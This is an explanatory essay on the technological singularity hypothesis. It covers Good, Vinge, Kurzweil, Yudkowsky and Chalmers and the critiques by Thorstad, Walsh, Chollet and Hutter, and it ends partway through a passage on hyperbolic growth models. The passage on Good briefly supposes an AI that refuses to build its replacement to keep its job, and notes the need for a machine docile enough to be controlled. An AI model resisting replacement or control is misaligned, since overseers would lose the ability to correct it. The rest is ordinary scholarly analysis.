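# The technological singularity hypothesis: what it predicts, what it adds to trend extrapolation, and how its name and content have been criticised

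## What the singularity hypothesis claims and where it came from

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point in history at which machines exceed human intelligence and drive technological progress so fast that the world after it has little in common with the world before. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the idea its name in the early 1980s, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil brought it to a wide public with a bestselling book in 2005. The singularity hypothesis is the expectation that this turning point will come. It consists of four claims:

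1. Machines will outthink humans.
2. Those machines will design better successors.
3. Technological progress will then accelerate sharply.
4. The result will be a break in history, beyond which nobody today can foresee what happens.

A person can accept some of these claims and reject others. Machines might outthink every human yet produce better successors ever more slowly, because each improvement is harder to make than the last. Progress might also accelerate but remain foreseeable, as a savings balance does under compound interest. And a single superhuman machine could act in ways that nobody had predicted, even if it never built a successor.

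In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policy makers that followed a volume of essays by supporters and critics, Eden (2016) concluded that all careful accounts of the singularity share three elements: superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity. His example of a dissenter is the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts the first two but denies the discontinuity. Chaisson argues that, on a cosmic scale, the arrival of superhuman minds would matter no more than the earlier arrival of other complex systems, such as life. His objection depends a good deal on the scale he chose, because an event can be unremarkable in the history of galaxies and still be a break for the people who live through it.

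Eden also found that writers use "singularity" for two scenarios, one in which machines overtake people and one in which people raise their own intelligence by merging with technology. He blames much of the confusion in the debate on this ambiguity, since writers tend to describe the machine scenario as a danger and the human one as a triumph. The hypothesis in its usual form, and in the four claims listed here, concerns machines.

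### Exponential growth, extrapolation and feedback

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate. A quantity that grows by 41 per cent a year doubles about every two years, and after twenty years it is roughly a thousand times its starting value. For a yearly growth rate *g*, the doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*), which is constant because *g* is constant. An exponential curve has no special moment, because the quantity grows by the same factor in every ten-year period, even though the curve looks flat early on and steep later.

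Trend extrapolation means forecasting by continuing a measured curve, without making a claim about what drives it. For example, someone is extrapolating if they note that computers have doubled in speed every two years for decades and predict that speed will double again in the next two.

Under these definitions, the claim that progress will "accelerate" can mean two things. Exponential progress accelerates in a weak sense, because each year adds more than the last. Progress accelerates in a stronger sense only when the percentage growth rate rises and doubling times shrink. A forecaster can predict the weaker kind by extending a straight line on a logarithmic chart, but needs a reason to expect a departure from that line to predict the stronger kind.

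Supporters usually base the hypothesis on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors, which then do the same. A recent restatement, Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion*, divides this work into three feedback loops, in which AI systems improve their successors' software, the technology of the chips it runs on, or the production of those chips. Forethought expects automation to reach software first, where the only delay is the time it takes to train a new model, and chip production last, where factories have to be built. On this account, if the software loop were too weak to drive an acceleration alone, the added effect of the hardware loops could still produce one.

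Writers also disagree about which quantity accelerates. Eden lists intelligence, computations per second for a fixed price, economic growth, and the rate at which energy flows through a given mass of a system. One of these could accelerate without the others. For example, computing could become a thousand times cheaper while the economy grew at its usual few per cent a year.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

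The idea of a historical break is older than the argument about machines that now supports it. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of his friend and colleague, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in the way people live. In his paraphrase, this progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue.

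Later writers have relied heavily on that single sentence. Eden overstates it in writing that von Neumann "forecasted the arrival" of the singularity. Ulam, writing from memory and in his own words, reported only that progress appeared to be approaching a singularity, and gave neither a date nor a cause. The passage does not mention thinking machines, although von Neumann spent his last years on the theory of automata. It describes acceleration and a break, and connects them only through the speed of change.

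The British mathematician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of these activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good argued that this would "unquestionably" lead to an "intelligence explosion", a runaway series in which each machine designs a more capable one, and that human intelligence would fall far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

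Good cited earlier versions of this idea in his own pieces from 1951, 1959 and 1962, and was puzzled that so few others had noticed it. On British television in 1962, B. V. Bowden had dismissed building a machine as clever as a man, saying that the usual method of making human brains is easier. Good granted that a machine of ordinary human ability would be a poor investment, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He gave no calculation for this figure, which matters because if the step from human level to far beyond it were long and expensive, the explosion might be slow to start or never start.

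He also considered a machine that refuses to design its replacement because it does not want to lose its job, as happens in a science-fiction story. He answered that such a machine could improve itself step by step by acquiring new equipment. The argument therefore does not require a separate successor at each stage.

Good was much less definite about speed. The word "explosion" suggests rapid growth, but he gave no rate, and his argument shows at most that better machines would follow, not how soon or how much better they would be. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but his argument doesn't depend on it, because it concerns what happens after the first such machine exists. He also wrote that the explosion would transform society "in an unimaginable way", which is close to the claim that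 nobody can foresee the outcome, but he did not develop the idea.

Vinge did develop the idea, and he came to it through fiction. He recalled in a 2001 interview, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, that he first used the term "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. His first printed version was a short opinion piece in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own and that the world would then "pass far beyond our understanding", and he compared the transition to the centre of a black hole. As evidence, he said that science fiction writers like him who wanted to set an intelligible story more than a century ahead had to put a nuclear war in between to hold technology back.

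Ten years later, Vinge (1993) set out the full hypothesis in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium sponsored by NASA. He credited Good with capturing the essence of the runaway and added the timing, which Good had left vague. He argued that superhuman minds would make progress "much more rapid", and saw no reason why that progress should not include creating still more intelligent minds "on a still-shorter time scale". He supported this with an analogy. Animals adapt mostly at the speed of natural selection, which tries out variations in the world. Humans can run trials in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such trials faster still would outpace humans in the same way. The analogy makes one large jump in speed plausible, but a series of ever shorter steps needs a further argument.

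At that point, in Vinge's words, "our models must be discarded". He insisted that superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity, and so distinguished his idea from von Neumann's, which he thought concerned ordinary technical progress. In the 2001 interview he credited von Neumann with the view that the future would become unknowable. Ulam's sentence is a weaker claim, since human affairs could lose their present form and still be predictable.

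In the 1993 paper, Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He based these dates largely on extrapolating the steady improvement of computer hardware, but he used an argument about intelligence to predict what would follow once superhuman machines arrived. He also described what people would see if the hypothesis were false. Early in the new century, hardware performance would level off because nobody could automate the design work that increasingly complex chips require. Powerful machines would exist, but nothing would "wake up", and progress would end. On this view, the hardware trend cannot continue for long unless machines take over part of the design, so forecasters cannot assume it will continue if the singularity fails to happen.

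Kurzweil instead reached the idea by studying technology trends. He says in Edge's *The Singularity* that he began these studies because inventors often fail by releasing products at the wrong time. From them he drew what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which he projected into the future. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), whose first chapter is in The Kurzweil Library, he defined the singularity as a future period when technological change is so rapid, and its effects so deep, that it irreversibly transforms human life. He put it at around 2045, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Progress at light speed*.

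Kurzweil's definition describes a period, whereas Vinge had described an event, and it mentions neither a superhuman machine nor a successor. Smarter machines are a large part of his forecast, but he expects people to merge with them. In *Reinventing humanity*, a magazine article published the following year, he wrote that "we will combine our brain power" with that of computers (Kurzweil, 2006). He is also far more willing than Vinge to describe life after the singularity, including details such as the medical uses of nanotechnology.

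### Yudkowsky's three schools

By 2007 these versions had become mixed up in popular discussion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to separate them in a short essay (Yudkowsky, 2007). He distinguished three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a strong claim.

*Accelerating change* is Kurzweil's school. Its core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so people who expect the next decades to bring only as much change as the last ones will underestimate it. In its strong form, it claims that change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, which forecasters can use to predict fairly precisely when a given technology, including AI, will arrive.

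The *event horizon* school, which Yudkowsky attributed to Vinge, is named after the boundary around a black hole. It holds that human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, so once technology improves on them, the future will differ in kind from the past and be stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that the future then becomes absolutely unpredictable. Predicting a chess computer's moves would require playing at its level, and by the same reasoning only a superhuman mind could predict what a superhuman mind will do.

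The *intelligence explosion* school, in which Yudkowsky placed Good and himself, starts from the premise that intelligence is the source of technology. If technology can raise intelligence, each gain helps to bring about the next. Yudkowsky compared the strong form to a nuclear chain reaction, in which the outcome depends on whether each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. At an average of 0.9, one initial improvement leads to about ten in total, counting itself, before the process dies out, whereas at 1.1 the fiftieth round alone contains more than a hundred improvements and the process is still growing. Above the threshold of one, he held, progress would run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons and would produce minds vastly more powerful than human ones before it met physical limits. Progress need not follow a smooth exponential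 curve.

Yudkowsky held that the three core claims support one another. Accelerating technology brings smarter minds sooner, and smarter minds make the future both faster and stranger. The strong versions of the claims, however, conflict. His example is a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to get a figure for 2099. The forecaster contradicts the strong event horizon claim by predicting what superhuman minds will achieve. He also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion claim, because the old doubling time should no longer hold once such minds do the research. Yudkowsky did not work through the conflict between the strong intelligence explosion and event horizon claims, but they are also in tension, because saying that intelligence will rise steeply in a chain reaction until it reaches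 physical limits predicts something about the world after superhuman machines.

The scheme sorts claims better than people. It lists Vinge only under the event horizon, yet his 1993 paper bases its date on a hardware trend and takes its idea of a runaway from Good. The difference between core and strong claims is also easy to overlook. *Which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was right?*, a later forum post, judged that accelerating change and the event horizon had been the most accurate schools and that the intelligence explosion had been wrong. The two favoured schools can both be right only in their core forms, and the post bases its case for the event horizon on how little chimpanzees understand of humans, not on any observation of machines. One reader replied that it was too early to name a winner because no singularity had happened yet. Another asked why a runaway that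 took a week instead of a day should not count as an explosion.

Yudkowsky also held that a thesis needs premises that lead to a conclusion, which a definition alone does not provide. This condition is useful for judging any version of the hypothesis. He rejected an older proposal to define the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, because nothing follows from that definition. Kurzweil's definition of it as a period of very rapid change would fail for the same reason if he had offered nothing else. But he also offers a set of curves, and his conclusion is as strong as the case for extrapolating them.

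A sceptic could go further and argue that much of the hypothesis is ordinary forecasting under a dramatic name. On this view, existing trends already lead to machines that outthink humans, as Vinge's own method of dating suggests, and exponential growth already means that every decade brings more change than the last. This raises the question of which of the four claims, if any, goes beyond extrapolating those trends.

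## Would a machine smarter than its designers build a better successor?

The claim about better successors relies less on measured trends than the other three. Good supported it with an argument, and if that argument is sound, machines will keep building better successors whether or not computer hardware keeps improving at its past rate.

An ultraintelligent machine, as Good defined it, beats every human at every intellectual activity, and designing machines is one of them. It follows that the machine out-designs people, but that is not yet the same as improving on itself. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, filled the gap. A machine that designs better than people do can design something more intelligent than the best machine within human reach. If people built it, it is itself no better than that best machine, so it can design something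 more intelligent than itself. (This presumes that the best human design still leaves room for improvement.)

Good's definition guarantees only one successor, because it compares the machine with people and not with other machines. For that successor to produce a better machine in turn, it has to be a better designer than the machine that built it, and the definition doesn't establish that. The series continues only if greater intelligence keeps bringing greater skill at designing intelligent machines, which Good took for granted. In a 1959 report, which Stafforini quotes, he had required only a machine "good enough" to design a better one, not one that beats people at everything, and wrote that an explosion would then "clearly occur". This earlier version depends on the same unstated assumption.

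### Chalmers's three steps

Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that anyone who rejects it has to say which step fails. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one that exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that person exceeds a mouse. He then argues:

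- *Equivalence:* there will be AI, within centuries.
- *Extension:* if there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
- *Amplification:* if there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.

He offers two arguments for the equivalence premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people will eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers who have foresight should manage it faster. He later gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role, partly because Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that even if intelligence evolves only by extraordinary luck, any creature that wonders about it will live on a planet where that luck occurred.

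The extension premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Brain simulation is similarly limited, because beyond a certain point a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution look extendible, since engineers nearly always find ways to improve a program or learning algorithm after it first works. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method extends without limit. Chalmers answered in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) that this premise needs only a small extension, from human level to just above it.

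Amplification requires one improvement to lead to many. If the first AI+ is better than its creators by some factor δ, and every machine can build a successor better than itself by at least the same factor, then after *n* generations intelligence has grown by a factor of at least δⁿ. With δ = 1.1, a gain of 10 per cent per generation, it takes 49 generations to reach a hundredfold increase. The series only has to last long enough to reach superintelligence.

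Chalmers uses the term "proportionality thesis" for the assumption that each machine can match the previous gain. The thesis holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If it fails, the series of machines can continue forever and still produce only a small total gain. In Chalmers's example, a 10 per cent gain leads to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, and the infinite series compounds to a gain of about 21 per cent. McDermott also pressed this objection, and Chalmers replied that his definitions require a minimum gain at every step. The reply is logically correct, but it only moves the doubt to the premise that such machines will keep appearing. Chalmers agreed that his argument may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and was mildly disappointed that none of his 26 commentators had concentrated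 on it.

His own evidence for the thesis is thin. He points out that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. He also thinks there are so many possible kinds of mind, and so many paths between them, that a series of designers is unlikely to get stuck near the human level. A teacher in one of his audiences parodied the argument by imagining a "superteacher", better than all others, who trains even better teachers, who train better ones again, in a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects this, because a teacher who is 10 per cent better does not produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and because the pupils' brains limit what they can gain. A defender of Good's argument has to explain why machine design is different. The absence of a fixed brain is part of the explanation, but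 it does not show how large the gains would be.

Chalmers also showed that the argument doesn't require a general notion of intelligence. It requires some capacity, such as programming, in which better systems can build proportionately better systems, and a link between that capacity and the ones people care about, such as scientific discovery. If the link is weak, programming skill might accelerate without much change in science or diplomacy.

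Every premise of Chalmers's argument includes the qualifier "absent defeaters". The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers present the argument and wrote about it for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, took this to exclude anything that might get in the way, which would make the conclusion empty. Chalmers's published definition covers only things that stop intelligent systems from using a capacity they have, such as a war, a shortage of resources, a ban, or a lack of interest in building successors. Diminishing returns do not count, because they would mean that the systems never had the capacity. Chalmers admits that the boundary is blurred for resources. If a machine could design a better chip but nobody could supply the factory, the argument's defenders might call the missing factory a defeater, while its critics might call it a refutation. Chalmers thought the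 most likely defeaters were motivational, meaning that people or machines would choose not to continue.

### Infinitely many generations in four years

Good's argument does not establish how fast machines would improve. To address speed, writers add a separate argument about fast hardware, which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out in 1985 and Yudkowsky condensed to a few lines in 1996. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and human-level AI systems running on those computers take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The AI systems then think twice as fast, so they finish the next two years' worth of research in one year, and the following two years' worth in six months.

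| Generation | Time it takes | Time since the start | Speed reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 times |
| 2 | 1 year | 3 years | 4 times |
| 3 | 6 months | 3.5 years | 8 times |
| 10 | 1.4 days | 1.4 days short of 4 years | about 1,000 times |
| 20 | 2 minutes | 2 minutes short of 4 years | about 1 million times |

The total after *n* generations is 4 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) years. This stays below four for every *n*, so infinitely many generations fit into four years. Chalmers adds that if each machine were also 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, both speed and intelligence would exceed every finite level by the end of the four years. Hutter (2012) remarks in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that Moore's law would then imply its own breakdown, through an acceleration instead of the slowdown that most people expect.

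The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes, among other things, that every doubling takes the same amount of work. If each doubling takes 50 per cent more work than the last, each generation lasts three-quarters as long as the one before, and the limit moves from four years to eight. If the work doubles each time, every generation takes two years, and progress returns to the ordinary exponential growth it started from. If the work grows any faster, progress slows down.

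Another assumption is that faster thinking shortens every part of the cycle. If making a new chip takes at least a month, however fast its designers think, there can be no more than twelve generations a year. Speed might still double every month, but it would not reach infinity at any date. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows more generally that growth cannot reach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time, the time one cycle takes, rapidly approaches zero. Ord also identifies a class of growth that earlier models had neglected, which is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity at a finite date.

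The calculation also works only if speed has no upper limit. Chalmers accepts that physics imposes one, so speed will not literally become infinite. He argues that human brains are probably nowhere near the limits of physics, and that machines which reached those limits would still be far ahead of people. This is a reasonable argument about how capable machines could become, but it gives little support to the four-year figure, which was meant to establish how long that would take. Yudkowsky marked his 1996 article obsolete and stopped endorsing its argument from hardware trends.

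### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) makes the most thorough attack on these growth assumptions in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. But he denies that their intelligence will then grow fast enough, for long enough, to exceed human intelligence by several orders of magnitude.

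Thorstad first considers how much growth the hypothesis requires. At 2 per cent a year, intelligence would need almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. Even if it doubled every two years, it would need 20 years. Many supporters therefore assume hyperbolic growth. In a model from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18. Thorstad regards this as an extraordinary claim, which starts with a low probability and so needs strong evidence. Fast growth often stops. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model projected that it would reach infinity by 2026. Demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

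Thorstad then gives reasons to expect the same of machine intelligence. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and he argues that machines will face this too because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves. Bottlenecks are another reason. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a computation without limit but cannot speed up the remaining tenth, the whole runs at most ten times faster. Self-improvement also involves mining, building factories and generating power, and a delay in any of these can hold up the rest. The last reason is physical constraints. The smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across, denser circuits need energy that threatens to overheat them, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars.

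Thorstad's most distinctive argument is that intelligence grows more slowly than the hardware it runs on. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, a roughly 33-million-fold increase. If intelligence grew in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, and Thorstad asks what that could mean. He cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential increases in computing power had produced roughly linear performance gains in each of five fields: chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. If that pattern holds, exponential growth in intelligence would require faster-than-exponential growth in computing power. Thorstad invited supporters to name a plausible measure that shows steady exponential gains, and wrote that nobody had yet done so.

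He objects that Chalmers's Turing example is a single data point from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Returns could have been high then and still fall later. The example also relies on equating intelligence with design ability, but some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and did not design computers.

Bostrom's argument is more detailed. He writes the rate at which intelligence grows as a fraction:

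rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality, and recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. An explosion requires optimisation power to rise while recalcitrance stays low. Thorstad finds several of Bostrom's scenarios plausible but thinks they would fall short of an explosion. For example, the first simulated brain would probably be easy to improve for a while, but Bostrom expects diminishing returns after that. According to the forum post *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, Thorstad also rejects Bostrom's historical evidence for falling recalcitrance, an 18-month doubling time that Bostrom drew from hardware and software trends. If the gains from hardware have been shrinking, recalcitrance has been rising.

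A commenter on that post gave the best answer to Thorstad's point about ideas. Each doubling of intelligence can be harder than the last while progress still accelerates, if the machines' research output grows faster than the difficulty. The same arithmetic applies in the halving sum, where a 50 per cent rise in the work per doubling delayed the limit but did not remove it. Rising difficulty alone therefore does not refute the hypothesis, and Thorstad's examples do not show whether difficulty rises faster than output. The commenter also thought that the strongest case needs no theory of intelligence. If investment in AI research makes a researcher-year of machine work cheap enough, machines could do orders of magnitude more intellectual labour than people, however clever any one machine is. On the burden of proof, the commenter pointed to studies in which economic growth has been speeding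 up over the very long run, so a further acceleration would continue the pattern.

Others in the discussion asked why growth must be "sustained". If a few days of rapid improvement put machines in control of events, the break has happened, even if the curve flattens afterwards. Someone defending the paper replied that short bursts of growth usually end like the population curve, with impressive results but no break in history. The reply added that proposing a few sudden leaps to superintelligence would avoid this difficulty but abandon recursive self-improvement, which was the original reason for expecting an explosion. Thorstad sets the bar at machines several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people because supporters such as Chalmers set it there. A supporter who claims only that machines will out-think humans by a clear margin needs much less growth, and much of Thorstad's case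 does not apply to that weaker claim.

The evidence on linear gains also has a weakness, because it depends on how progress is measured. Chess and Go use Elo ratings, in which every additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten. A program that gains the same number of points each year therefore improves linearly in rating but exponentially in its odds of winning.

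### The scale problem

The problem with Elo ratings applies to every version of the claim that intelligence will explode. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh points out that exponential growth becomes linear when measured on a logarithmic scale. The same progress can be scored as 1, 2, 4, 8 on one scale and 0, 1, 2, 3 on the other. Chalmers had conceded in 2010 that for any measure on which his argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it fails. He wrote that the measure therefore has to match what people ordinarily mean by far greater intelligence.

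Hutter shows that rescaling a measure of intelligence can even make it go to infinity. He and a colleague had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, averaged over all of them with more weight on the simpler ones. Every agent scores between zero and one, and AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, has the highest possible score. On this definition, intelligence has a ceiling and cannot explode. In a world where the only task is chess and perfect play counts as 1, the best program's score *I* might climb steadily towards 1. Reporting 1/(1 − *I*) instead turns 0.9 into 10, 0.99 into 100 and 0.999 into 1,000, and the number goes to infinity as play approaches perfection. Hutter calls this a mathematical singularity but doubts that it is a real explosion, because each step improves the program's chess only slightly.

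He accepts that superhuman machines could be important despite the ceiling. Nobody knows how far below it humans are, and the gap may be large. A tiny advantage can also decide who survives in a competition, as a fraction of a second can decide a race, so a gain in intelligence that is small on every reasonable scale may still have large effects.

Hutter imagines a society of software minds living in a simulated world that someone then runs faster. Their thoughts and surroundings speed up together, so the inhabitants notice nothing unless they can see the real world outside, which appears to slow down. If the speed-up is hyperbolic, they live through an endless future in a finite amount of outside time, yet none of them becomes any cleverer. Outside observers see events become too fast to follow and eventually look like random noise. This would be a speed explosion, but it is hard to say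 who, inside or outside, would witness an intelligence explosion.

Chalmers replied that a real speed-up would not be uniform. Some processes would keep their old pace, so the inhabitants could measure the speed-up against them, and they could also notice the effects of better algorithms. He also doubted that speed and intelligence are as distinct as Hutter's example suggests. A being that did in one second what the hundreds of scientists of the Manhattan Project did in five years would be far beyond any human in practice, whether its advantage was called speed or intelligence. Hutter also considers what happens when only the thinker speeds up. It can reflect longer before each decision, which should improve its decisions, but it receives less new information per thought, and there may be a limit to how much it can learn by reflecting on a fixed set of facts.

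The shape of the curve depends on the scale chosen for intelligence, so neither a supporter's steep curve nor Thorstad's straight-line measures can settle whether an explosion would occur. Both sides can avoid this problem by measuring effects that do not depend on such a scale, such as how many years of human research a machine completes in a month.

### Is the human level a threshold?

Many accounts assume that progress will accelerate sharply once machines match human intelligence. Walsh sees no reason for this. Human intelligence varies, and he asks whether a machine would have to surpass the average person or the cleverest who ever lived. People have repeatedly learned from astronomy and biology that they are less special than they believed. Supporters answer that humans are special in the relevant sense because they are the only animals able to design intelligent machines. Walsh replies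 that this assumes what they need to prove, that human designers are good enough to build a machine that starts runaway improvement.

He is right that nothing guarantees it. But Chalmers's version does not depend on the human level being a natural threshold. The human level matters because people are the present designers, so a machine that designs better than they do is the first that can improve on what they could have built. Chalmers also allows that a less intelligent machine might start the process if it were good at improving itself.

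Walsh's stronger argument is that being good at a task differs from being able to get better at it. A system that uses machine learning to understand text does not improve the learning algorithm by doing so. When he wrote in 2016, deep learning had greatly improved speech and image recognition, but people had made every improvement to deep learning itself. People also find it much easier to learn a particular skill than to become better learners. This is a good objection to the idea that any very capable machine will improve itself automatically. It is weaker against Good's argument, because his ultraintelligent machine is by definition better than people at everything, including machine design.

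Walsh adds that speed alone doesn't produce intelligence, since a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess, and that no amount of computing can solve some problems. He also gives a simple example of diminishing returns, in which a machine improves by half of its original level, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on forever without more than doubling. Walsh nevertheless expected superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years, though he thought people might have to program much of that intelligence themselves.

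### Chollet on science and surroundings

In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), the AI researcher François Chollet models why returns would diminish. The number of scientists grew exponentially for centuries, and computers became about a million times faster between 1960 and 2012, yet he judges that physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the fifty years before. He argues that the first people to enter a field make the important discoveries that need the least effort. In a simulation with a fixed stock of discoveries of random value and difficulty, the first researcher contributed 801 points of impact on average, the second 310 and the third 246. On this account, exponentially growing resources only offset the rising difficulty, so progress is linear.

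Chollet applies the same idea to an AI system that studies AI and uses each discovery to work faster. Each discovery is worth less than the last, so the system's total knowledge approaches a fixed limit. Its speed depends on that total, so its speed levels off too, while the value of each new discovery keeps falling towards zero. Progress therefore fades out unless the system gets exponentially growing computing power.

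The conclusion depends on assuming that knowledge has a limit and that the speed of discovery depends only on knowledge. If each discovery instead shortened the time to the next by a constant factor large enough to outweigh the loss in value, progress in the model would accelerate. Chollet also says that with an infinite stock of discoveries, progress would be proportional to effort. He acknowledges that he chose the random distributions because he had no data, and that progress could be exponential for a while if there were many large discoveries to make. He asks readers to treat the model as something they found on a random blog. The model does show that self-improvement is compatible with stagnation.

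Chollet later objected, in a 2017 essay whose summary Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, that general intelligence does not exist. In his account, a brain is one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture, and at present the environment, not the brain, limits what people can do. Most human intelligence is stored outside the head, in tools and institutions, and this larger system has long been improving itself without an intelligence explosion. On this view, a better artificial brain would soon be limited by its surroundings.

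Yudkowsky answered in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had mocked the belief that intelligence gives its owners almost supernatural power over their environment, and Yudkowsky replied that this described humans well. He also played down self-improvement, which he now saw as only one part of the wider question of how much a system's abilities grow with more resources and optimisation. Programs that play Go had recently improved very fast without redesigning themselves. The example supports him on speed, but Go is a closed game in which a program can generate its own practice, so it does little to answer Chollet's point about the wider environment. Chalmers had answered a similar objection from critics who stressed bodies and culture. He said that if intelligence needs them, designers can give machines robotic bodies and the company of other machines.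 That would make the project more expensive but not impossible. It would also add processes that run at the speed of the physical world, and delays of that kind invalidate the halving sum.

### What researchers believe

Specialists have long disagreed about this. Chalmers sorted 26 journal commentaries on his paper and found about four that wholeheartedly expected an intelligence explosion, eleven or so that were sympathetic, three that were mildly sceptical and seven that rejected it. The commentators included philosophers, AI researchers, a physicist and an economist. They were invited, so the count shows a range of views but not how common each one is.

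Larger surveys have mostly been about when human-level AI will arrive. Thorstad cites one from 2016 by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which the median respondent gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI within 40 years and 90 per cent within 100. In another, by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, the median estimate among highly cited AI researchers was a 50 per cent chance by 2050. These forecasts predate the current generation of AI systems and are now mainly of historical interest. They also concern Chalmers's equivalence premise, not his amplification premise, which is the part of the argument most open to doubt. Walsh's forecast of superhuman machines by about mid-century is close to these medians, but he thought a runaway unlikely.

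## What existing trends predict on their own

Someone who doubts that machines will improve themselves in a runaway can still expect them to overtake people, as Walsh did, because extending a measured curve is enough to support that expectation. Such an extrapolation consists of a quantity, a curve that fits its past values, and a range over which the curve should hold. The range of Moore's law, for example, ends at the latest when transistors would have to be smaller than atoms. Forecasters usually state the quantity and the curve but often leave out the range, which is the hardest part to estimate because it requires some idea of what drives the curve.

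### The growth law

A single equation covers most of the curves in this debate:

I' = k·I^p

Here *I* is the quantity, *I'* is the amount by which it grows per unit of time, *k* is a positive constant that sets the pace, and *p* determines how strongly growth depends on the level already reached. Dividing both sides by *I* gives the percentage growth rate, k·I^(p−1). Three cases follow:

- *p below 1:* the percentage rate falls as the quantity grows. There is no ceiling, but each doubling takes longer than the last. With *p* = 0 the curve is a straight line, and with *p* = ½ it rises with the square of time.
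- *p equal to 1:* growth is exponential, with a doubling time of ln 2 / k.
- *p above 1:* the percentage rate rises with the level. This is hyperbolic growth, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date.

In the hyperbolic case the time left until that date is

T = 1 / ((p − 1)·g)

where *g* is the percentage growth rate at the start. A quantity that starts out growing at 2 per cent a year with *p* = 2 becomes infinite after 50 years. It doubles in the first 25 years, again in the next 12.5, and again in the next 6.25, which is the same arithmetic as the halving sum for machines that do research on their own hardware. With *p* = 1.1 the date moves to 500 years, and with *p* = 1 there is no date at all, so a small error in *p* can matter more than anything else in the forecast.

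The number of people or machines cannot become infinite, so a hyperbolic curve must stop describing the world some time before *T*. That date is best read as an upper limit on how long the fit can hold. The value of *p* also depends on the scale used to measure the quantity, as Hutter's and Walsh's examples of rescaled intelligence suggest. *p* is most meaningful for quantities with natural units, such as people, dollars or hours.

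### Infinite population on 13 November 2026

The best-known hyperbolic forecast is the population model that Thorstad used as a warning. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published it in the journal *Science* in November 1960. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted this curve to them:

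N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

*N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. The denominator reaches zero at 2026.87, or Friday, 13 November 2026. The formula corresponds to a *p* of about 2 in the growth law, so the percentage growth rate rises in proportion to population, and each doubling takes about half of the time remaining before that date.

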